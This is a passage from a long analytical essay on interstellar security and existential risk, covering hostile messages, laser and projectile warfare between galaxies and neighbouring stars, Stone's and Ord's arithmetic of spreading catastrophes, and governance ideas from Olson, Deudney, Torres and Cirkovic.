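Sending a message takes far fewer resources than sending a fleet. A message also arrives without warning and can reach every listening system. Whether it does harm depends on the people who receive it, and it cannot affect settlements that have stopped listening, as Rendall expects many to do.

Hacking is the extreme case of Sandberg's point that knowledge makes an attack more efficient, because someone who knows a target perfectly can find the one input that makes it fail. Distance limits this, since whatever an attacker at Proxima Centauri knew about Earth's computers would be more than eight years out of date by the time their message arrived.

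Software sent as a message can spread only if somebody runs it or a flaw in the receiver lets it take control. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, expects defenders to win eventually, because encryption takes far less computation to use than to break. He is probably right about well-designed systems, but settlements that inherited the same receivers would share any flaw in them, so a message that took over one settlement's receiver could work on all the others, however long the settlements had been independent.

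Persuasion is harder to filter out, since people read foreign ideas partly to learn from them. Millidge sets this problem aside by imagining a unified civilisation that constantly corrects its own errors, but real settlements might not be unified or correct their errors so reliably. A creed that persuaded its followers to give up their defences, or to lock in one ruler permanently, could spread if each converted system converted more than one other.

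Because light delay means a message reaches nearer systems first, more distant ones can take the simple precaution of waiting to see its effects before acting on it. Suppose a message takes ten years to ruin any society that acts on it. A system 10 light-years from the sender receives it in year 10 and collapses in year 20. A system 100 light-years away in the same direction receives the message in year 100 and sees the collapse in year 110, so a rule of waiting 11 years before acting on foreign messages would protect it. Systems in other directions would have to wait longer, and the rule would fail against a message that took centuries to do its damage.

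### A war between galaxies

In a 2026 video for the research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin retells Millidge's November 2025 essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each side is a single civilisation that controls its galaxy, uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing important left to invent. He assumes known physics, so neither side can use wormholes or travel faster than light.

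**Lasers.** Each side powers lasers with Dyson spheres, structures built around its stars to collect their light. Together, Andromeda's lasers might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a single target. Overcoming the gravity that holds Earth together takes about 10³² joules, so the beam could blow the planet apart in a thousandth of a second. (Millidge and Wiblin both say microseconds, which looks like an arithmetic error.) There would be no warning, because light from the firing would arrive at the same time as the beam.

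The beam is hard to aim. Attackers in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can predict where a star or planet will be after those five million years, but not where a habitat will be if it changes course at random. Lukas likewise argues that people can defend things by "jiggling" them unpredictably, and he puts the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50 per cent.

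*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, an unsigned critique of Millidge's essay, objects that the beam would spread out too much. The radius of the spot is about

r = 1.22 λL/D,

where λ is the light's wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror or array that sends it. With a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, an array 1,000 kilometres wide in Andromeda would produce a spot 29 million kilometres in radius. Keeping the beam on Earth's disc would take an array about 4.5 million kilometres wide, roughly 12 times the distance from Earth to the Moon. Millidge was thinking of thousands of kilometres, so he made the weapon sound much too easy. But the critique overcorrects. It calls for an array hundreds of times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, whereas its own formula gives less than that distance even for a spot only 300 kilometres in radius. A civilisation that can enclose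 stars could presumably build that.

According to the critique, lasers spread across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle. They could, however, follow a firing plan sent out 100,000 years earlier, which is enough for a surprise attack on planets.

**Relativistic projectiles** hit their targets at a large fraction of the speed of light. They need no explosives. One tonne at 90 per cent of the speed of light carries as much energy as nearly 28,000 one-megaton bombs. Unlike a beam, a projectile can carry sensors and thrusters to look for its target as it approaches and change course.

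It is also slower than light, so the defenders may see it coming. The warning time is D/v − D, as before. For a launch from Andromeda at 90 per cent of the speed of light, that is

2,500,000/0.9 − 2,500,000 ≈ 278,000 years,

which Wiblin rounds down to 250,000. This is the most they could get, and only if they saw the launch. A projectile that they first noticed inside their own galaxy might still give them decades or centuries.

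Defenders can deflect an incoming projectile instead of destroying it. A laser can blind its sensors, burn material off one side and push it slightly off course, after which it will almost certainly miss everything because space is so empty. *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* doubts that this would take little energy, and estimates 10²⁰ joules to deflect a projectile of a million tonnes. Launching that projectile at 90 per cent of the speed of light would take at least 10²⁶ joules. Even by this estimate, the attacker uses about a million times as much energy as the defender.

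**Invasion fleets.** Invaders have to slow down when they arrive, and a rocket has to carry the propellant to do it. If its exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping one tonne of ship from half the speed of light takes about 242 tonnes of propellant. The exhaust would point at the defenders and could shine for thousands of years. A magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without propellant, but it would glow too. Any invaders who survived would face a galaxy's industry with their own supplies millions of years away. Millidge expects invaders to be useful only late in a war, when small self-replicating probes might get through damaged defences and multiply inside the target galaxy.

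To survive all this, the defenders would take hydrogen out of their stars and use it to fuel billions of habitats on irregular orbits. They would also keep spare factories hidden and cold, spread sensors far outside the galaxy and scatter dust along likely approaches so that fast projectiles would light up when they hit it. Wiblin quotes Millidge's remark that attacking such a civilisation would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog." One of Millidge's refuges, the shadow of a giant black hole, looks like a bad place to hide because, as noted in the critique, the hole's gravity would bend the beam around it and focus the light on the far side.

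Millidge concludes that a prepared civilisation would be extremely hard to wipe out, and that attacking it would use more resources than the attacker could gain from its galaxy. Wiblin gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which would end up with more of them by converting its own galaxy than by attacking another. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker that values destruction for its own sake, although it would still have to defeat the civilisation.

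### A war between neighbouring stars

Containing dangers within single star systems depends on what happens between neighbouring systems, where distances are about 600,000 times shorter. Millidge himself says that attack and defence would be much more evenly matched there, with only a small advantage for defence.

| | From Andromeda | From a star 4 light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the aiming information when a beam arrives | 5 million years | 8 years |
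| Longest warning of a projectile at 90 per cent of light speed | 278,000 years | 162 days |
| The same at 99 per cent | 25,000 years | 15 days |
| Width of a laser array that keeps its beam on Earth's disc | 4.5 million km | 7 km |

A neighbour four light-years away would have 4/0.9 − 4, or 0.44, years of warning if somebody saw the launch, which is still a useful amount of time. If the first light the defenders detect left the projectile when it was one light-hour away, a little farther than Jupiter is from the Sun, they have less than seven minutes. (*SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* gives a figure of over an hour because it leaves out the light's travel time.) They would need to give the projectile much more sideways speed, but this would still take far less energy than the attacker used. The hard part would be finding and hitting thousands of small, dark objects in time.

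Dodging a beam also becomes harder. Suppose a habitat changes its speed in a random direction just after the attacker sees it, then coasts. The attacker, who knows only how far it could have gone, widens the beam to cover every possible position. Ignoring gravity, the habitat would receive the following amounts of light, as multiples of normal sunlight at Earth:

| Change of speed | One star's full output, from 4 light-years | 10³⁵ watts, from Andromeda |
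|---|---|---|
| 1 metre per second | 1.4 million times | 940 times |
| 100 metres per second | 140 times | A tenth |
| 1 kilometre per second | 1.4 times | A thousandth |

A habitat can dodge a beam from Andromeda easily by changing its velocity by 100 metres per second, but it needs a change of about a kilometre per second to survive an attack by an armed neighbour. Present-day rockets can manage several times that, so a small habitat could dodge the neighbour's beam, though a planet could not. The habitat would have to keep dodging for as long as the neighbour might fire.

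*Colder Wars* argues that attackers in an interstellar war would have an overwhelming advantage and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. An attack could come from any direction, and its victims might not know who was responsible. Raiders could creep into the outer Solar System and throw local comets at Earth, or steal a comet from one neighbour and throw it at another. During the Cold War, each superpower knew that the other could identify an attacker and retaliate. Victims of an interstellar attack might retaliate against the wrong system, so the threat of retaliation would deter nobody.

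*Colder Wars* is right that an attacker would be hard to identify, but it overstates the rest of the threat. A comet from 40 times Earth's distance from the Sun would take about 46 years to fall to Earth's orbit. Pushing it harder would shorten the trip but make the comet easier to notice. The essay also concedes that planets have advantages over ships: they can hide people deep underground, use oceans to absorb heat and build much larger lasers. A comet with its own laser might survive long enough to hit, since it would only have to delay the defenders, who would have to stop it completely. The essay leaves open which side would win, but then assumes the attacker would.

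A first strike would also be a poor way to become safe. Habitats on irregular orbits might survive it, other systems might see it, and the striker would still have all its other neighbours to fear. A war that ruined two of 1,001 systems would be a local disaster, since civilisation would keep the other 999. It would be more serious if a system decided to attack everyone within range, because a single armed star could threaten hundreds of thousands of others.

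### What could reverse the advantage

Spreading out is the safest way to live in Millidge's galaxy, but it is inefficient. A dense swarm of collectors close to a star makes the best use of its light, and a compact cluster of computers computes faster than a dispersed one. Both are easy targets. If an attacker spread another star's full output evenly over a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, the collectors would receive about four times as much light from the beam as from their own star. If the attacker swept the beam across a thousandth of the swarm at a time, each part would get 4,000 times as much. Collectors could not escape by moving within the swarm, because the beam would eventually cover all of it.

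Each system would therefore have to choose between wealth and safety, and those that chose wealth might grow faster. A reader of Stone's essay claims that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm is virtually invulnerable to extinction unless our physics is badly wrong. That may be true of the civilisation as a whole if it also keeps habitats elsewhere, but a civilisation living entirely inside the swarm would be badly exposed.

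New settlements have a different weakness. Millidge compares two equally advanced civilisations, and *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS* objects that his conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, when real rivals would usually be unequal. Every settlement starts with one ship and a few machines. For its first centuries it might lack the large lasers, distant sensors and places to disperse to that an older neighbour would have. Millidge accepts that an attacker could easily destroy an inexperienced civilisation. Wiblin says the same of humanity today, since everyone lives on a planet whose orbit an advanced enemy could predict far in advance. He takes some comfort from Earth's long survival, which suggests that no advanced, genocidal civilisation is nearby.

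Wiblin expects the galaxies to be settled in a few million years and whoever takes them first to keep them. If he is right, strong defence would make the long run peaceful but raise the stakes of the settlement period, when defences are weakest and attackers have the most to gain by seizing a system before its owners can defend it.

Millidge's accounting also assumes that attackers have to supply the energy that does the damage. A chain reaction would get most of that energy from the target. If a small device could make a star explode, a cheap probe might destroy an entire system, and the defenders would have to stop every such probe before it reached the star. Nobody knows how to do this to an ordinary star like the Sun. Vacuum decay would be worse, because an attacker could start it in their own system. It wouldn't gain anyone territory, but one system could use it to destroy all of them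 even if conditions were defence-dominant in the usual sense, with every system safe from conquest.

### What strong defences leave for a higher authority

If established systems can hold off machines, weapons and hostile AI, they do not need a singleton to protect them from each other. A cruel or reckless neighbour could ruin its own system and perhaps a few young ones, but civilisation would survive. Much of Stone's case would then fail, because most of the danger in a galaxy of independent systems would stay within the system that created it.

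Two jobs would still take more resources than any one system could reasonably commit: watching uninhabited systems where machines could replicate, and protecting new settlements until they could protect themselves. Neither obviously requires a singleton. Neighbouring systems could share the watching, since one telescope can serve many systems, and founders could send defences along with the settlers. Strong defences would not stop a system from tormenting its own people, or prevent a race for unclaimed stars.

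Defences strong enough to keep invaders out of a settled system would also keep out police. If one system began building a device to trigger vacuum decay, its neighbours might see the work in time and still be unable to stop it. Strong defence makes a singleton unnecessary against ordinary attack, but it also makes a singleton much harder to impose on systems that have already armed themselves, which is a problem if physics allows even one weapon that no defence can stop.

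## How more settlements can raise the total risk

If physics allows such a weapon, every new settlement adds another group of people who might use it on purpose or set it off by accident. More settlements still protect civilisation against local disasters, but they also raise the chance of a disaster that reaches everyone.

Growth does not protect a civilisation from every threat, although the more familiar view is that bigger civilisations are safer. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), which makes the case for looking for very large alien civilisations, holds that threats to a spacefaring species decrease as it grows. It expects even machines sent to exterminate life to fail eventually, because colonies on the far side of the galaxy would have millions of years to improve their technology before the machines arrived. If the machines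 improved as well, they would amount to a galaxy-spanning civilisation themselves. Astronomers would then still have a large civilisation to look for, but this would not protect the colonists. A head start of millions of years would not help them against vacuum decay either.

### Small chances in many places

Stone thinks that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of being numerous and spread out. Suppose each star system has a chance g of starting a spreading catastrophe in any given century. If n systems act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − g)ⁿ, and the chance of catastrophe is

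1 − (1 − g)ⁿ.

While the total risk is small, it is roughly n × g, so doubling the number of systems doubles the risk. Risk grows with time in the same way, so a thousand systems run as much risk in one century as a single system runs in a thousand centuries.

If g is one in a million, a single system takes 69 million years to reach an even chance of disaster. A million systems take 69 years, and a hundred million take about eight months. Stone imagines a galaxy with hundreds of millions of independent systems and concludes that one of them is practically certain to start a catastrophe. Stone guesses that somebody would do it to end suffering on an astronomical scale, but the argument hardly depends on the motive.

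The blogger Bentham's Bulldog named this the "vulnerable universe hypothesis", after Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, with star systems replacing the states and individuals that nobody can reliably restrain. Forethought likewise calls it a "statistical inevitability" that some systems will go badly wrong as their cultures drift apart.

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. It claims that splitting up adds more risk than it removes, because astronomers can predict the events that would destroy a star system, but nobody can predict how separated civilisations will develop. This doesn't follow, because an unpredictable risk can still be small, and a civilisation that develops strangely endangers other systems only if its effects can reach them.

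### Ord's model

Toby Ord had already argued that backups cannot protect against correlated risks. In his reply to Stone, he added that more settlements make some of those risks more likely, and he offered a simple model that includes both the benefit of more settlements and the added risk.

In each century, every inhabited planet has a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation on that planet alone, and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it everywhere. Survivors resettle any lost planets before the next century. Civilisation therefore ends only if every planet fails in the same century or one of them destroys all the others. Writing q for the 10 per cent and g for the one in a million, the total risk per century is

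1 − (1 − g)ⁿ(1 − qⁿ),

which is very close to qⁿ + ng when both parts are small.

| Planets | All fail separately | One destroys them all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 1 in a million | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 2 in a million | 1 per cent |
| 5 | 10 in a million | 5 in a million | 15 in a million |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 7 | 0.1 in a million | 7 in a million | 7.1 in a million |
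| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 63 per cent | 63 per cent |

To find the minimum, compare what one more planet removes with what it adds. Going from n planets to n + 1 lowers the chance of separate failure by qⁿ − qⁿ⁺¹, or qⁿ(1 − q), and adds about g to the chance that one planet destroys the rest. Another planet reduces the total only while

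qⁿ(1 − q) > g.

The sixth planet removes 9 in a million from the total risk and adds 1 in a million. The seventh removes 0.9 in a million and adds 1 in a million, so the total rises very slightly. At about 105,000 planets, the total risk is back to 10 per cent, the same as with one planet.

Ord says his numbers are arbitrary, but total risk is also lowest at a few planets or a few dozen with other numbers. If the shared danger were a million times rarer, the safest number of planets would rise only from six to twelve. If each planet had a 50% chance of dying out every century, the safest number would be 19.

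The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear sites could increase the danger they were meant to reduce. Aircraft designers face the same trade-off. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of jet engines, in which 40 per cent of engine failures, such as fires, knock out all the other engines too. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one engine, and each has a small chance p of failing during a flight. The chance of losing the aircraft is then p with one engine, about 0.8p with two and about 1.2p with three. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

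*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes an accident of this type. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded in flight. The other two engines still worked, but fragments cut all three hydraulic systems, which were meant to back each other up, and left the pilots with almost no control.

### A galaxy of 100 billion systems

Ord also considers a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems. To hold the total risk at 1 per cent per century, it would need

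1 − (1 − g)ⁿ = 0.01, so g ≈ 0.01/10¹¹ = 10⁻¹³.

Each system's chance of starting a catastrophe in a century could be no more than one in ten trillion. Ord thinks that people might reduce the risk to 1 per cent within a few centuries without much difficulty, but he is less sure that one in ten trillion is possible. He adds that although the actual chance has to be this small, people could reasonably have much larger doubts about whether they had achieved it.

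At a steady risk of 1 per cent per century, the civilisation would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 years without anyone starting a catastrophe, and light takes ten times that long to cross the galaxy. Ord suggests that the risk per system would have to keep falling both over time and as people settled more systems. He calls this a huge challenge if they add billions of systems within a few centuries.

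### What the arithmetic assumes

**Constant risk.** The formula treats g as known, but a reader of Stone's essay objected that nobody knows its value. If physics rules out every spreading catastrophe, g is zero, and any number of systems would be safe from one. If there is an even chance of that, and g is otherwise one in a million, a galaxy of 100 billion systems has a 50 per cent chance of disaster instead of near certainty. Disaster is therefore "practically certain" only if the danger exists. In a 2026 follow-up, Stone puts the chance that such dangers are real, and could destroy a galactic civilisation, at between 20 and 70 per cent, with the estimate varying from day to day.

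Long survival would be some evidence that the universe is the safe kind. After five centuries with a million settled systems, people who started with even odds could be 99 per cent confident of this if they could treat their survival as ordinary evidence. They couldn't quite do that, because nobody survives to observe the other result, and a bubble that started 50,000 light-years away might not have reached them yet.

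Stone replied that a galactic civilisation needs a coin that always lands heads, but might be unable to tell it from one that lands heads 99.9999999 per cent of the time. If 100 billion systems each flipped the second coin once a century, it would land tails an average of 100 times per century, so the civilisation would discover the difference quickly, but too late to do anything about it.

If better safety halved each system's risk, g, every century and the number of systems stayed the same, a galaxy that started with a total risk of 1 per cent per century would have a 98 per cent chance of never causing a catastrophe. But if the number of systems doubled every century, the same improvement would only keep the total risk at 1 per cent per century.

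Backups might also make people careless. Farnam Street quotes Sagan's account of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers worried that a rubber seal might not work properly in the cold, but managers approved the launch after an official reminded them of a second seal. The cold affected both seals. People in one star system who thought of the others as their backup might likewise take risks that they would otherwise refuse.

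Systems with the same institutions may make the same choices. If 100 billion systems belonged to 100 groups, and everyone in a group always acted alike, there would be only 100 independent decisions. If each carried a one-in-a-million risk per century, the total risk would be 0.01 per cent per century.

However, systems that make the same choice can still get different outcomes. Suppose all 100 billion systems agree that an experiment is safe enough to run, and each runs it once, with a one-in-a-trillion risk of catastrophe. The chance that at least one run starts a catastrophe is almost 10 per cent. The risk of accidents therefore grows with the number of settlements, even if all of them are run competently and with good intentions. This is the part of Stone's argument that struck Ord most.

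**Equal ability to do harm.** The model gives every planet the same g. In reality the chances differ, and a few reckless places could make up most of their sum. A million careful systems, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per century, together contribute 0.1 per cent. One system with a 1 per cent chance contributes ten times as much.

Many systems might add nothing to the total risk, because they could not start a catastrophe even if they tried. According to *Destroying the universe*, it is very unlikely that anyone could trigger vacuum decay in the near term with the resources of the Solar System. If triggering it took the resources of 1,000 stars, 100 billion systems could make at most 100 million separate attempts at once, and each attempt would require a thousand systems to agree or be conquered. Stone's argument is therefore much stronger for dangers that a single system could start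 than for those that require a large part of the galaxy.

### Counting governments instead of people

Ord's model leaves out population. He reasons that a well-governed star system is safer than its most irresponsible citizen, because other people can stop that citizen, while the galaxy may be no safer than its most irresponsible system. Doubling a system's population would probably not double its chance of triggering vacuum decay, but doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the overall chance, since any one of them could decide not to prioritize avoiding the risk.

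This is convincing if the dangerous machine is enormous, because a government would almost certainly notice an accelerator many times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. It is less convincing for self-replicating probes or harmful messages, which a small group might make in secret. A system with ten billion inhabitants could then contain many independent sources of risk, as the Earth does in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

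The total risk depends on how many groups could start a catastrophe without anyone being able to stop them, and sharing a government can reduce that number. If 100 billion systems formed federations of a thousand, and each federation could restrain its members, there would be 100 million independent actors. Each federation could then run a thousand times as much risk as a system acting alone, for the same total. But the federations would have to police their members across light-years.

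### Powerful, divergent and abundant

In the 2026 follow-up, Stone argues that catastrophe becomes inevitable only when the actors in space are powerful enough to start one, divergent (they act independently and their values can drift apart) and abundant (they live in many places). By "actors" Stone means anything with goals, including civilisations, AI systems and very powerful individuals. Removing any one of these three features would reduce the danger.

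Stone's main proposal for limiting power is a cap on the resources anyone may own, which somebody would have to enforce. The alternatives below are meant to make enforcement unnecessary, or at least to resolve the issue when people establish a settlement.

#### Moral convergence

Advanced civilisations might all reach the same moral conclusions, either because there are moral truths to discover or because similar AI systems and incentives lead them there. Stone thinks this may be one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. The civilisations would only need to agree not to do things that might destroy everyone.

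But that agreement would have to be almost universal. If 99.9999 per cent of 100 billion systems converged, 100,000 would not. If each of those carried a one-in-a-million risk per century, they alone would bring the total risk to almost 10 per cent per century.

Shared values would not prevent mistakes about facts either. Suppose 1,000 systems all want to avoid disaster, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous experiment is safe. At least one will almost certainly go ahead with it. Convergence could also be fatal if every system reached the same wrong answer, for example that the universe contains too much suffering to be worth preserving.

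#### The same institutions everywhere

Settlers could take the same constitution or AI system to every star. Stone suggests that a central location could send these systems updates about newly discovered dangers. This would reduce divergence without waiting for moral agreement, but a mistake at the centre could spread to every settlement.

Identical backups can fail for the same reason as the systems they back up. Downer recounts that this happened on the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996. The guidance computer produced a number too big for it to handle and shut down. An identical computer took over, but the same error shut it down a few milliseconds later. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

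Using different designs would avoid this, but it would make it more likely that at least one design has a fatal flaw. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of containing one. If every system uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all have the flaw. With ten independent designs, the chance that all are flawed falls to one in a hundred billion billion, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to almost 10 per cent. Forethought notes the same trade-off in its plan to send an AI enforcer with every probe. If the enforcers are identical, one bug could affect them all, but using more designs makes it more likely that one will let a system go rogue.

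Ten designs are clearly better against system-bounded risks, because the settlements with sound designs survive. But a single well-tested design may be safer against spreading risks, because one flawed design could be enough to destroy everyone. A civilisation that faces both might use the same safeguards everywhere against spreading risks and vary everything else, including life-support systems, politics and food.

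#### Settlements that cannot do the harm

One kind of answer that Ord suggests is to ensure that almost no settlement is able to destroy the others. He gives three examples:

- Some systems could have no people and contribute in another way, such as collecting energy with robots or producing pure happiness.
- Some could be home to people who flourish in fairly low-tech utopias.
- Some could contain virtual worlds, maintained by machines, whose inhabitants have no way of affecting anything outside.

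These would greatly reduce the number of dangerous systems. If only one in a million of the 100 billion systems could start a catastrophe, each of those 100,000 could have a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so per century, and the total risk would still be about 1 per cent. That chance is a million times higher than the 10⁻¹³ allowed for each system if all 100 billion were dangerous.

Each example has a weakness. Someone who took over the robots that collect a star's energy could use the resources they control for a dangerous project. A low-tech society might not stay low-tech, since people on Earth went from the first telescopes to nuclear weapons in less than 350 years. The virtual worlds would be safe only if the machines that ran them were safe. Stone also notes that some thinkers, such as the philosopher David Pearce, believe digital minds cannot be conscious. If Pearce is right, nobody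 in a virtual world populated only by digital minds could enjoy it.

Ord also suggests identifying every possible spreading risk in advance and building several layers of safeguards against each. This would let people live in fully capable settlements, but it would fail against a danger that nobody had thought of.

#### Fewer settlements

People could also stay in a few star systems. Stone considers keeping civilisation at home, letting it grow in digital worlds and using other stars only for resources. That would limit the number of human actors, but it would not stop aliens from starting a catastrophe.

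If humanity could safely have filled the galaxy, permanently limiting itself to six stars would give up most of its potential, which is an existential catastrophe by definition. Stone replies that goals can change, and gives the example of Antarctica, which people once expected to mine and now protect for wildlife and research.

Whether staying small is worthwhile depends on whether physics allows someone to start a catastrophe that spreads between planets. If it does, then with Ord's numbers eight planets would last about 125,000 centuries on average and a thousand planets about 1,000 centuries, so civilisation gets about a million planet-centuries in total either way. Beyond about eight planets, expansion mostly makes the same amount of life happen sooner. But if nobody can start a spreading catastrophe, a thousand planets can support 125 times as much life as eight in every century, at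 no extra risk. This is a good reason to learn more physics before making a permanent choice.

### Doing without a standing authority

Moral convergence needs no authority at any stage, but nobody can guarantee it. Outposts run by simple machines need someone to choose a safe design before launch, but no supervision afterwards, provided that the machines cannot redesign themselves and nobody takes them over.

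Shared institutions and low-tech settlements are harder to maintain. If the inhabitants are free to change the rules, some of them eventually will. If machines stop them, those machines are a standing authority and may be a local singleton. The caretakers of a virtual world would have the same kind of power over it. None of these arrangements requires an interstellar government. But if the machines in every star system enforced the same rule and nobody could overrule them, together they would come close to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, even if they never communicated.

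All these arrangements also depend on what the first settlers take with them. While everyone lives around the Sun, states could inspect each departing starship and turn back any that lacked the agreed safeguards. Once settlements launch their own ships, inspectors around the Sun could no longer check every departure, and one group that left without the safeguards could settle thousands of systems without them.

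## When agreements between star systems are enough

Settlers who leave without the agreed safeguards endanger other star systems only if the effects of their mistakes can reach that far. Even then, the other systems may not need a common ruler. Countries manage shared rivers, air and diseases without one, through treaties, payments and threats, though not always well.

### How large a government each danger needs

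The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (1969) that a government responsible for a particular job should have borders that match the area its work affects. *Fiscal federalism and political decision structures* explains that otherwise some benefits or costs fall on people outside the borders, and the government disregards those effects. For example, a town that empties its sewage into a river considers the harm to its own residents but not to people downstream.

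By this principle, each star system should handle its own shield against flares, while every system that a bubble could reach should help prevent vacuum decay. Musgrave (1971), in *Economics of Fiscal Federalism*, points out that different services spread over different areas, so the principle calls for different, overlapping jurisdictions. A body that covered the whole galaxy to prevent vacuum decay would have no claim to run anything else. Its powers would be much narrower than those of a singleton, which can also control taxes and territory.

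Olson's principle determines how wide an arrangement should be, but not how strong. Its strength depends partly on how the members' efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compares three rules. Suppose five star systems put 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of effort into something that benefits them all:

| What counts | Result | Example on Earth | Example between stars |
|---|---|---|---|
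| Total effort | 15 | Cutting greenhouse gases | Paying for a shared fleet |
| The best single effort | 5 | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering that an experiment is dangerous |
| The weakest effort | 1 | Eradicating smallpox | Never starting vacuum decay |

Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies these rules to relations between countries, and the examples on Earth come from his short article "Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods" in *Resources*. If an asteroid were about to kill everyone, a single country would pay to deflect it because saving itself would be worth the cost. Eradicating smallpox took every country's help. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and the disease might have survived if health workers had not isolated that patient. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the same campaign could succeed today. He considers climate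 change the hardest of the three problems because each country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes any.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested how volunteers behaved under different rules for combining their efforts. People left the work to others least often when the result depended on the weakest effort, and most often when it depended on the best. This seems encouraging for vacuum decay, since a careless star system would destroy itself along with everyone else.

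But self-preservation is too weak an incentive here. Suppose 100 billion systems have ten billion inhabitants each, and one of them is considering an experiment with a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying every system. The expected loss is a hundredth of a life among its own inhabitants, but a billion lives across the whole civilisation. A system that cared only about itself would go ahead for a very small benefit. The volunteers also all wanted the reward, whereas someone who wants to destroy everyone has no reason to be careful.

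### Deudney's union without a world state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney links the size of a political union to the reach of violence. He argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that security requires avoiding both anarchy and unchecked hierarchy, and that technology has enlarged the area in which people have to do so. He measures that reach by "violence interdependence", roughly how much deadly harm people can do to one another. Nuclear missiles made this interdependence intense across the whole Earth. In *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), Deudney therefore expects either a catastrophic war or some form of authoritative world government.

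He does not mean a world state. In the past, states formed when one group subdued its neighbours or when outsiders threatened them all. Nuclear weapons make rivals easy to destroy but hard to conquer, and the Earth has no outside enemy, so a world state cannot form in either way. Strong defences around each star would prevent conquest in much the same way.

The alternative Deudney (2024) proposes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* is a set of mutual restraints. Theorists often compare states to billiard balls, but he argues that nuclear weapons have turned them into eggs, which need an egg carton rather than a bigger billiard ball. Under his proposal, nobody would keep nuclear weapons ready for use. Each member would store the means to rebuild them at heavily defended sites monitored by the others, and more than one authority would have to approve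 their use. Members would also have the right to leave.

That right means the union is not a singleton, but it could still keep a danger contained if leaving gave everyone else enough warning. Deudney calls this lengthening the fuse. Between stars, building the weapon must take a departing member longer than it takes the others to hear that it has left and send a force. If the force travels at half the speed of light, the news and the journey together take about 13 years for Proxima Centauri and 300 years for a system 100 light-years away. Inspectors who already lived there could act sooner, but only if they had the means to stop their hosts.

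Deudney's theory does not imply that every interstellar civilisation needs a government, because it ties the need for union to how vulnerable states are to each other. If established star systems can defend themselves as well as Millidge expects, they are much less vulnerable to each other than nuclear states are, so they need less of a union. A weapon that no defence could stop would reverse this conclusion.

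### Four questions to ask of any danger

Together, these theories suggest asking:

- Does the harm cross the boundary of the star system where it starts?
- Can outsiders defend themselves?
- Can anyone undo the harm, or punish it in a way that deters others?
- How many actors could cause it?

The number of actors matters most when a single violation would ruin everyone. If a treaty has enough parties, one of them will almost certainly break it, but that may be tolerable if the others can defend themselves or recover.

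| Danger | Crosses the boundary? | Can outsiders defend themselves? | Can anyone undo or punish it? | How many could cause it? | What would probably serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between established systems | Yes | Usually | Partly | Many | Defences, alliances and deterrence |
| A wasteful race for empty stars | Yes | Not easily | Only by penalising the sponsors | Few at first | A treaty made before departure, with limits on launches |
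| A broken contract | Yes | Yes, by refusing to trade | Slowly | Any trader | Norms and reputation |
| An alien attack | Yes | Perhaps, if they cooperate | Unknown | Unknown | Alliances |
| Mass suffering in one system | Not physically | They are safe, but the victims are not | Not for the victims | Many | Rules set at founding, then pressure and offers of refuge |
| A trigger for universal destruction | Yes | No | No | Depends on physics | A treaty if it takes many stars, but something close to a singleton if it takes one |

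### Torres and Cirkovic on war

Torres would reject the first row of the table, expecting war in space because nobody could police space. Torres says of settlement, "the longer the delay, the better" (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions). The settlers would belong to many species, cultures and religions, and Torres thinks they would live in "perpetual anxiety" even when they were not fighting.

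Cirkovic replies that aggression, defence of territory and favouritism towards relatives are products of natural selection, and that descendants who design their offspring or copy themselves as software would have lost much of this behaviour. This is one of his weaker arguments, because rival goals and ideologies can also cause conflict, as he admits, and selection could return in a new form if the settlers who seized the most stars left the most successors.

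Cirkovic is more convincing about distance. Torres treats settlements on Mars, around nearby stars and in other galaxies as the same problem. Cirkovic considers delays of minutes or hours trivial, and compares delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. He argues that only delays of millennia or more would have the effects Torres fears. The comparison with ancient empires understates the delays between stars, because messages in those empires took weeks or months. People would have to live about 50 times as long as they do now for an exchange with Proxima Centauri to take the same share of their lives as a two-month exchange does today.

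Cirkovic also doubts that raiding would be worthwhile. Defenders who were losing could destroy everything worth taking except the star, so raiders might travel for years and gain nothing.

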